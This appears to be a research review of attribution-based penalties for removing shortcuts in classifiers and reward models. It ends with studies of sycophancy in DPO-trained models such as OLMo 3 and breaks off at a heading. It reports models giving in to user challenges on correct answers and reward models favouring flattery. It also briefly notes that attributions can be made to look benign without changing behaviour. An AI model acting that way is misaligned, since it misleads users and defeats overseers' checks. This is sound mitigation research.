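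On images of simple shapes, the classifier judged models correctly from their attribution maps 80% of the time when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the image, compared with 50% by chance. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the maps contain much information about shortcuts that people often can't see. But extracting that information took 140 training models per artefact, which would be impractical for auditing one large reward model.

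### Newer tests on language models

Many recent comparisons of attribution methods on language models have returned to deleting or masking tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the tokens with the highest attribution, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. A faithful attribution should have a large comprehensiveness drop and a small sufficiency drop. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that researchers use several measures of faithfulness that aren't equivalent. One is whether the attributions add up to the change in output, which is automatically true of any complete method.

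*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews. The method it introduces was more faithful on all three than gradients, Integrated Gradients and several attention-based methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods on questions about images. Its insertion score measures how well the model's output recovers as the highest-ranked tokens are restored, and its deletion score measures how much of the output survives as they are removed. On questions the model answered correctly, the best method, VTRACE, had an insertion score of 0.603, compared with 0.493 to 0.560 for the others. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.344, compared with 0.380 to 0.459. On questions the model answered wrongly, VTRACE had a smaller lead on insertion, scoring 0.591 to the next best method's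 0.572.

These scores rank methods, but they don't show how close the best one comes to the model's true dependence. The samples can also be narrow. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods on six language models but only seven prompts. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings are also highly sensitive to what replaces a deleted feature.

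Random attributions provide a limited check on a metric, since a good metric should score them poorly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) ran this check with Llama on film reviews. The random attributions scored poorly even though they were the most evenly spread, which suggests that the metric does not just favour methods that spread attribution over many words. Several methods also outperformed raw attention, which agrees with the earlier result on beer reviews.

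*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) is closer to a planted-feature test. Its data contain no link between the class and any particular word or position, yet attribution methods still assigned more importance to certain words and positions. A method that tends to do this for the opening words of a response could, for example, overstate a reward model's reliance on an opening compliment.

### Concepts inside language models

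Token tests don't directly assess attribution to a concept direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes closer. For 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, it compares the attribution to each feature with the effect of steering, which changes the feature's strength inside the model.

With a linear classifier, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the size of the steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.256. Their correlation with its direction was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's weights predicted direction better, at 0.410. With a small neural network as the classifier, SHAP and Integrated Gradients reached about 0.28 for size, and no method significantly predicted direction.

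Size matters more than direction for a penalty, but a correlation of 0.256 means that one ranking explains under 7% of the variation in the other. The measured agreement was also lower when the researchers steered every token instead of only the last, so the attribution may be better than these figures suggest, or steering may be a poor standard for judging it.

An attribution can also be accurate for a direction that doesn't represent the intended concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond more strongly to text with step-by-step reasoning than to other text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in response. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, such as "wait", into text without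 reasoning.

Inserting the words activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Ma and colleagues judged each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting the words, so ordinary text would probably activate fewer of them. For the features that passed this test, a language model wrote further counterexamples, either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all the criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

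Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders tend to capture simple cues rather than more varied patterns. A difference of means may not have this tendency, but it can also pick up a cue that appears in only one of its two sets of examples.

### Explanations of reward models

The closest test on reward models evaluates explanations in words. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model sees two responses, one of which a reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that could explain the difference. To check a proposal, the researchers add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. They use these results to train the explainer further.

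The table gives the percentage of proposals that passed both checks. The last column shows the best of three trained explainers for each reward model.

| Reward model | Earlier contrastive method | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

Even the best explainers failed more than half the time. If every rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of the proposals would pass by chance. The best explainer for the first reward model also predicted which response the reward model preferred with 91.6% accuracy. An explanation can therefore predict a preference without identifying what caused it. But some failures may come from the rewrites, because the researchers rewrote each response only once, whereas Reber and colleagues rewrote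 twice to cancel side effects.

Zhou and colleagues' design would also suit reward models. A researcher could choose the winner of each pair at random and insert "Yes, you are right." into it. Any reward model that ranked new pairs far better than chance would have to use the phrase, so the researcher could check whether an attribution method found it. Wang and colleagues built a dataset with this phrase, but it doesn't provide such a ground truth because a model could also have ranked its pairs by correctness.

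### What a failed test proves

Defenders of an attribution method can often blame a poor result on the test. Deleting a word may create a text unlike any in the model's training data, so the change in output partly reflects the unfamiliarity of the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effect of a specified change within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included changes of that kind. Gradients fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and deletion methods fail the second unless training included deletions.

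A better reference point can help, such as the clean version of an image that contains an artefact. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two images. The attributions at each layer add up to the difference between the two outputs, and the method uses them to choose which layer to repair. The paper reports successful repairs with as few as one clean image. For a reward model, the equivalent would be two responses that differ only in agreement. But comparing their scores would directly measure the model's reliance on agreement, so attribution would add only information about where in the network the difference arises.

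The inputs are a less convincing explanation for the failures in the planted-feature tests, because Zhou and colleagues establish the true dependence from the labels and the model's accuracy, without deleting anything. Methods such as LIME and SHAP still need replacement values, and better values might have improved their scores. But the plain gradient doesn't need replacement values, and it also failed to find the artefacts consistently.

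A stronger defence is that a measure can be too noisy for diagnosis and still work in training. In the reward model with one weight for quality and one for agreement, suppose each response's attribution to agreement equals the true weight $w_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. At $w_2 = 1.10$, the attribution for any single response would be mostly noise. The average penalty would be $w_2^2 + 16$, or 17.21, compared with 16 for a model that ignores agreement. But the noise adds the same 16 whatever the weight, so the average gradient is still $2w_2$, or 2.20. With 1,000 responses, its standard error would be about 0.25, and training would shrink the weight almost as if there were no noise.

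This argument holds only if the errors average out and don't depend on the model's weights. The errors in the planted-feature tests were often systematic. If a method gives blur no attribution in any image, more images won't help, and the penalty won't discourage reliance on blur. Other researchers have shown that someone can deliberately make a model's attributions look benign without changing its behaviour. Fel and colleagues evaluate behaviour separately from the penalty, so they don't depend on attributions alone.

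## Training experiments on classifiers with a planted shortcut

Only a training experiment can show whether an imperfect attribution is good enough to train with. The simplest such experiment trains a classifier with a penalty for relying on a planted shortcut, then tests it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy drops on that data, the classifier relied on the shortcut. A comparable test for a reward model requires rewriting responses, which often changes more than the unwanted feature. But planted shortcuts are also easier to penalise, because a grey square in an image is easier to mark than agreement in a conversation.

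### Early experiments with marked inputs

Ross and colleagues first tried their penalty on small networks. One of their datasets, Decoy MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without a penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the gradients there, accuracy on the test images with squares rose to the same level.

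Another dataset joined measurements of tumours to unrelated measurements of flowers, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%. With a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same whether or not they were present.

The penalty worked with few annotations. In a third experiment, a network could classify tiny images by the colours of either the four corners or three pixels in the top row. Without the penalty, it always learned the corner rule. Penalising its use of the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

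Choosing the penalty's strength is harder, because validation data normally contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it can score better. Ross and colleagues' rule is to match the size of the penalty to that of the classification loss. This gave the highest accuracy on test data without the shortcut, and making the penalty ten times larger or smaller reduced accuracy only slightly. With much larger penalties, the network did no better than chance.

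A low attribution after training isn't enough to show that the penalty worked. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained networks with the same penalty. On their version of Decoy MNIST, test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as without the squares. They also scored how strongly several attribution methods highlighted the square. The score fell from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, which the penalty targeted, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% for GradCAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME.

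On photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut was a coloured patch, training clearly changed the attributions and all three scores fell, but accuracy did not improve (88.4% before and 88.1% after). Friedrich and colleagues suspect that these photographs contain other shortcuts, such as dark corners.

### Words that a hate-speech classifier should ignore

Researchers often collect hate-speech datasets by searching for keywords, so classifiers can learn to treat words that name a group as signs of hate. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a classifier that labelled "Women are goddesses" as hateful. Earlier researchers penalised the attributions of a fixed list of such words, but Bose and colleagues update the list during training.

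After each pass through the training data, their method uses a small labelled sample from a second dataset to find words with high attributions in misclassified posts. It drops words that also have high attributions in correctly classified posts with the same predicted label. Of the rest, it keeps only those that the classifier also associates strongly with that label in the training data. During the next pass, the loss includes the squared attributions of these words, which pushes the attributions towards zero.

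The researchers trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, on one of three datasets and tested it on another. They report macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the hateful and non-hateful classes equal weight. The average score over six pairs of datasets was 57.3 without a penalty. With a penalty, it was 57.6 to 58.8 for fixed lists, depending on the attribution method, and 58.4 to 58.9 for updated lists.

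These gains are small, and for some pairs the scores varied by several points between runs with different random starting weights. The updated lists brought a statistically significant improvement in three or four of the six pairs. Part of the gain didn't depend on using attributions to select the words. Penalising words chosen because their frequencies differed between the two datasets gave an average of 58.0, compared with 58.4 for the updated list with the same attribution method. The datasets also differ in more than a few words, so these scores measure reliance less directly than tests with a planted shortcut do.

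### Reliance between the training examples

A gradient penalty applies only at the training examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, illustrate this with a classifier that has one useful and one irrelevant input. The penalised classifier's decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant axis at every training point, as intended, but it curved between the points, so changing the irrelevant input could still change the prediction.

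Shrinking all the network's weights straightened the boundary, but this also smooths the model's response to useful inputs and can make it less accurate. For Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models whose smoothness can be set directly, Heo and colleagues prove that zero gradients at the training points prevent reliance on the irrelevant inputs elsewhere only if the model is very smooth. They got their best results by combining the gradient penalty with a second term, which penalises wrong answers when the irrelevant inputs change. Errors fell by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

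Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, change the gradient penalty itself. Instead of the gradient at a training example $x$, they penalise the largest gradient in a region around it:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The change $\xi$ therefore affects only irrelevant inputs, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. If the largest gradient in the region is $\delta$, changing the irrelevant inputs by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. (Ghitu and colleagues state a slightly looser limit.)

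This addresses saturation, because a search over a wide enough region would find a rise between two flat parts of the readout.

Finding the largest gradient exactly takes too much computation in a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues test three approximations. The first tries random changes and takes the largest gradient among them. The second uses gradient steps to search for the worst change. The third calculates an upper limit on the gradient across all allowed changes. They tested on two synthetic and three real datasets, with networks as large as BERT and the image classifier ResNet-18. They report that, compared with the best earlier methods, theirs made 20% fewer errors on test data and were 6 percentage points more accurate on average. Annotations on 20% of the training examples were enough, and their quality mattered more than their number.

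The search takes a lot of compute because the masks cover many pixels or words. Along a single concept direction, the search would vary only one coordinate, so a similar penalty on a reward model could take much less compute.

### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues used their own version of Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds, to test penalties on a concept direction. They combined photographs of birds with pictures of land or water, and the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. The background therefore predicted the label as well as the bird did, and there were no counterexamples for a developer to give more weight.

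The test set contained 256 other birds, half from each class, each shown on both backgrounds. This gives four groups of 128 images, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring group. A model that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it would misclassify every bird on the wrong background.

To find the background direction, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both land and water, giving 128 images. They subtracted the average activation for the land images from the average for the water images. The same birds appear in both averages, so features of the birds themselves should largely cancel. This step didn't require labels for the birds.

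The model was DINOv2, pre-trained on unlabeled images, followed by a small three-layer readout. Fel and colleagues trained both parts and recomputed the direction every 100 steps. Averaged over three training runs, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty. With a penalty at the last layer of DINOv2, it rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution measure. With a penalty at block 9, an intermediate layer, it ranged from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle.

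The improvement over training without a penalty is far too large to be sampling error. The differences between measures at the last layer are less informative. With 128 images in a group, one image changes the group's accuracy by 0.8 points, and the standard error near 95% accuracy is about 2 points. Averaging over training runs doesn't remove this error, because all the runs use the same test images.

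The 8-point gap at block 9 is harder to explain by chance. The measures are guaranteed to agree only for a linear readout, and here the readout includes every layer above block 9. The readout levelling off could explain why Gradient × Input did worse than Shuffle, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The penalty also depended on information that the training set lacked. In the training images, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a difference of means computed from them would have mixed background with bird type. The paired images separated the two because half of them showed a bird on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy measures only what the output relied on, not whether the background could still be read from the activations.

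### Choosing the direction

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout, so the activations could not change. They compared two directions fitted to the same balanced images. A Gradient × Input penalty along the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% with both linear and nonlinear readouts. A penalty along the direction of a logistic probe gave about 80%. This agrees with the theory that the best direction for detecting a feature can be the wrong one to penalise.

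Part of the gap could instead come from Fel and colleagues using the same $\lambda$ for both directions, which gives a weaker penalty along the probe's direction if the activations vary less there. But they also tried random variations of each direction, and worst-group accuracy fell as the directions moved away from the difference of means.

### Chest drains in X-rays

The next experiment concerned a shortcut that arises in medical practice. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues selected 1,152 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. They trained a linear readout on RAD-DINO, a frozen image model for X-rays.

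Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same readout reached 56.0% when trained on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the disease. Penalties along the difference of means between images with and without drains closed most of this gap.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could find the shortcut without drain labels. They used a sparse autoencoder to split RAD-DINO's activations into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best distinguished X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 described what each of these features responded to and scored it from 0 to 10 under two prompts. Under the first, it scored whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. Under the second, more general prompt, it scored whether the feature marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 scored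 at least 8. These 38 included features for drains, electrode leads, printed text and the borders of images.

Next, the researchers ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly they activated the selected features. They paired high-ranking images with low-ranking ones that had the same diagnosis. The average difference within these pairs gave one direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave more. Penalizing eight directions together worked better than penalizing one, perhaps because drains differ in side and position or because the features covered several shortcuts. Some penalties on several directions matched or exceeded the result for balanced training data.

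This result is encouraging for developers who can't name a shortcut in advance, but only the general prompt tested whether the language model could find an unnamed one. The first prompt already described the kind of shortcut to look for. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which someone who didn't know about drains couldn't have done.

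The test also had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. A penalty that scores slightly above balanced training is therefore not clearly better. The scores of 33.3% and 56.0% correspond to about 8 and 14 correct answers in the worst group, and even 56.0% would be a poor result for a medical classifier.

### The random-annotation control

A rise in test accuracy doesn't prove that a penalty worked by changing which features the model relies on. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Such models often ignore the image and give the most common training answer for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 test data expose this problem because their common answers differ from those in training.

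HINT and SCR use human annotations of the image regions that matter for a question. Both add a loss term that encourages the answer to be more sensitive to those regions than to others, as measured by gradients. Like a penalty on an unwanted feature, this term trains a model on its own attributions, although the methods differ in other ways. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong annotations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

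| Annotations | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Human, with relevance reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The wrong annotations helped about as much as the human ones, with no statistically significant difference between them. Models trained with the two kinds of annotation were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra term works as a general regulariser. It makes the model fit the training data less closely, so it partly forgets which answers were common, and this happens to help when the common answers change.

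They tested this explanation with a term that used no annotations or attributions and only pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The human annotations did have some effect on which regions influenced the model. But even with them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant in only about 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

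Faulty annotations may have hidden some of the benefit. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many questions in such tests lack the visual information a model would need. In the training data of a related dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. Faulty annotations could explain why good annotations added so little, but they don't explain why random ones added 8 points.

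Other methods have passed the same test. *VisFIS* (2022) describes a later method for visual question answering. On one dataset, it raised accuracy on shifted test data by 4.7 points over the best model trained without annotations. With a different model, the gain was 1.07 points. The paper reports that the improvements disappeared when the annotations were random.

Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar control on Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing. With correct masks, Ross and colleagues' penalty raised test accuracy by 19.9 and 31.1 points. With arbitrary masks, it raised accuracy by only 3.3 and 1.4 points, so most of the improvement came from penalising the right pixels. CDEP, which penalises a different kind of attribution, failed the control, raising accuracy by 18.2 and 18.4 points with correct masks but also by 17.8 and 12.2 points with arbitrary ones. A third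 penalty, based on second derivatives, reduced accuracy by 22.1 and 37.3 points with arbitrary masks.

For a penalty on a concept direction, the equivalent control penalises a random direction at the same layer with the same measure. In DINOv2's 384 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the background direction (the absolute cosine is typically about 0.05), so penalising it should hardly restrict reliance on the background. If worst-group accuracy still rose above 90%, the improvement would have to come from something else, such as slower or smoother learning.

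The two penalties must also be equally strong, and using the same $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee this. A researcher could adjust $\lambda$ until both penalties start at the same size, or shuffle the "land" and "water" labels before calculating the difference of means. Shuffling gives a direction that still reflects how activations vary between real images.

Fel and colleagues partly served this purpose by varying the penalty's direction on Waterbirds. If the penalty had worked only as a general regulariser, its direction should have mattered little, but worst-group accuracy fell as the direction moved away from the difference of means. This is good evidence that the penalty acted on the background when DINOv2 was frozen. When the whole model is trainable, a penalty can also change the activations and slow learning in the layers below, so a random-direction control is still needed in that case.

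## Experiments on sycophancy in preference training

Sycophancy is harder to penalise than a background or a grey square, because it has no fixed place in a text and because agreeing with the user is often right. One method uses a model's activations to detect sycophancy and subtracts the detector's score from the reward, which requires no attribution. An attribution penalty instead penalises how strongly the preference margin depends on a sycophancy direction. The main test of such a penalty used a language model that had grown more sycophantic during DPO, although its training pairs contained hardly any sycophancy.

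### Subtracting a probe's score from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations and replaced the reward with

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with its response, $R$ is the original reward and $S$ is the probe's score, which is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others.

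This subtraction penalises the presence of sycophancy, whether or not the reward model relies on it. If the reward model has one weight for quality and one for agreement, and the probe measures agreement perfectly, the new reward is $w_1\cdot\text{quality} + (w_2-\lambda)\cdot\text{agreement}$. With $\lambda = 1.10$, the weights (1.10, 1.10) become (1.10, 0), as intended. But the weights (2.20, 0) become (2.20, −1.10), so a reward that did not depend on agreement now penalises it. An attribution penalty would not change that model, because its attribution to agreement is already zero.

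Much therefore depends on what the probe counts as sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on opinion questions gave a positive score to any agreement, even with the statement that the earth is round. They added questions about film reviews, in which a response counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. Two more datasets covered open questions and comments on poems. The four datasets had 398 examples in total, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.

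The researchers then asked an open language model, OpenChat-3.5, to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They generated up to 32 comments for each poem and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. GPT-4 judged whether this comment was more positive than one written for a user who had expressed no opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often this happened for liked poems and for disliked poems, which would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion. Another model, Starling-LM, had rates of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

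In a test on 300 poems with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the corrected reward narrowed it further. So a reward model does not always favour flattery, and subtracting the probe's score can reduce flattery in either case.

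These results only cover choosing among finished responses. Nobody trained OpenChat on the corrected reward, and an assistant trained on it could learn to write flattery that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman also left the effect on general performance to later work. The probe's training data closely resembled the test, since one of its four datasets contained comments on other poems that users liked or disliked.

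### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A probe score can change a preference margin only if the two responses in a pair get different scores. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the scores hardly seem to differ. They studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply DPO, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

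To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. They chose questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then challenged the answer with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong after the challenge, averaged over the 11 messages.

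For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after it. Reinforcement learning then left it about the same.

Yet the preference data contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn of conversation. A text search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and in those both responses did what the user asked. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate whether each response endorsed the user's view, and it rated 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones as doing so. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time.

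In OLMo 3's preference data, agreement with false claims was much more common among the rejected responses, so DPO should have reduced it. This counts against the simpler explanation that the data favoured agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains formally how sycophancy can grow from data that do. The reward model learns that agreement is good, and stronger optimisation then pushes the assistant further towards it.

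Blank and colleagues look for the cause in the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and the worse response from a pool of 23 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' account, a large contrast between the two responses is critical for the gains from DPO, and the two kinds of pairs bring complementary gains. But the strong model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the weak one.

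DPO could pass on this difference in the following way. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, then the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the first and the second model would write response $y$. Training therefore favours whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one. If that includes giving in, the reward for giving in should be roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' sycophancy rates. For a ratio of 22.5, this is 3.1.

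To test the idea, the researchers rewrote the responses with nine models from three families and trained 15 versions of OLMo 3. The logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Training on the original strong-weak pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%. With the labels swapped, so that the weak model's responses were preferred, training lowered the rate to 0.6%.

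The increase in sycophancy comes more from the contrast between good and bad responses than from the preferred responses themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses produced less than half of the increase, while six other training methods that compare good and bad responses produced at least as much as DPO. The effect also appeared in a second model, Tülu 3 8B. Its official DPO stage had slightly reduced sycophancy, but training on strong-weak pairs more than doubled it.

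The swapped labels are strong evidence that the increase comes from the contrast between the two writers, but weaker evidence that the writers' sycophancy matters. Larger models in the study tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects differences in ability, and the 15 versions reuse the same nine writers. A cleaner test would compare writers of equal ability that differ in sycophancy. The formula describes responses like those in the data, but doesn't explain why a preference learned from ordinary requests should carry over to a user's challenge. One possible explanation is that the strong model is more obedient and the test partly measures obedience, since several challenges are instructions such as "Correct yourself."

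Blank and colleagues could not trace the increase in sycophancy to particular pairs. They compared the model's activations before and after DPO to find a direction for the change in behaviour, then removed the pairs whose two responses differed most along it. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In an earlier study, removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. In another experiment, training on about 75,000 randomly chosen strong-weak pairs produced the full effect, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

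### The penalty on OLMo's preference margin

Fel and colleagues tried to prevent the increase in sycophancy while keeping the pairs, and they measured sycophancy with the same kind of test. They would count the method as successful if sycophancy stayed at its level before DPO and the model learned as much from the pairs as it would have without a penalty.

The penalty needs a direction that represents giving in. For their most fully documented run, the researchers took it from the checkpoint before DPO, so they didn't have to train a sycophantic model first. They asked this checkpoint 280 MMLU questions and challenged its correct answers in 17 ways. The checkpoint gave in during 2,217 of the resulting conversations and held firm in 2,489. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of these two sets, taken over the final reply after block 17.

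A direction that separates two sets of replies may not affect behaviour, so Fel and colleagues also tested several candidate directions by steering. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answers. The best candidate came from paired replies that opened with a phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". Steering along it varied the rate of changed answers from 0% to 90%, and the replies remained coherent. Steering along a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%.

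They then ran DPO on 124,942 strong-weak pairs, all single-turn, so no user in the training data challenged an answer. Each step added a Gradient × Input penalty on the margin. Unlike standard DPO, theirs divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length, which keeps long responses from getting larger rewards simply because they contain more tokens. One pass through the data took 975 steps.

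With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model ended near the target, with sycophancy still close to its starting level and average accuracy on six capability benchmarks close to that of the model trained without a penalty. The model kept DPO's gains on general reasoning and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty worked both with a fixed direction and with one recomputed during training. Changing $\lambda$ traded sycophancy against performance, and trying values between 0.1 and 1 was enough to find a good setting.

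Fel and colleagues report similar results for OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. (OLMo 3 has no model between 7 and 32 billion parameters.) The results for the largest model are the least informative of the three, because DPO increased its sycophancy less than that of the others, leaving an increase to prevent that was small compared with the uncertainty.

### Other ways to prevent the increase

The comparison included several methods that change the data, the reward or the activations. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe most of them as ways of "explaining away" an unwanted feature. If something else already accounts for the feature in the preferred responses, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

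| Method | What it does during training | Result on the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Makes every update smaller | Less sycophancy, but less learned from the pairs |
| Data filtering | Removes the pairs that score highest along a sycophancy direction | About the same trade-off |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a sycophancy score from the reward | About the same trade-off |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that calls for sycophancy | About the same trade-off |
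| Shuffle or Noise penalty | Penalises the change in the margin when the coordinate changes | Similarly poor |
| Preventative steering | Adds the sycophancy direction to the activations | Better than the trade-off, but worse than Gradient × Input |
| Gradient × Input penalty | Penalises the margin's slope times the coordinate | Close to the target |

The lower learning rate is the most useful comparison because any method that makes DPO less effective will also reduce the sycophancy that DPO causes, much as even random annotations helped in visual question answering. For the same loss on the preference pairs, the Gradient × Input penalty left the model much less sycophantic than a lower learning rate did, so the penalty did more than slow down learning.

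Reward shaping uses Papadatos and Freedman's formula with the implicit reward instead of an explicit one. The preference margin then changes by $\lambda$ times the difference between the two responses' sycophancy scores. In Blank and colleagues' ratings, preferred responses scored on average 0.010 lower for agreement than rejected ones. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting such scores would raise the average margin by only 0.01 and, if anything, make the model slightly more likely to learn agreement. The positive results on poems are consistent with this, because the comments on poems differed visibly in how much they flattered the user.

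Filtering has the same difficulty. Fel and colleagues asked a language model to judge the pairs, and it marked fewer than 1% as sycophantic. In those, the sycophantic response was more often the rejected one than the preferred one. Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest along their best direction caused a small but statistically significant drop in sycophancy. That would leave about 95,000 of the strong-weak pairs, more than the 75,000 that Blank and colleagues needed to produce the full effect. In the training data, the direction's strongest activations were mainly on formatting and sentence boundaries, much like those of a random direction.

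These methods can work when the unwanted feature is visible. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of its fine-tuning examples and adding preference pairs in which only the preferred response had the trait. Reward shaping, inoculation prompting and steering usually reduced the trait substantially, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits. The poor results on OLMo, where the feature seems to be spread thinly across the data, therefore don't show that these methods fail in general.

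### Whether the penalty reduced reliance

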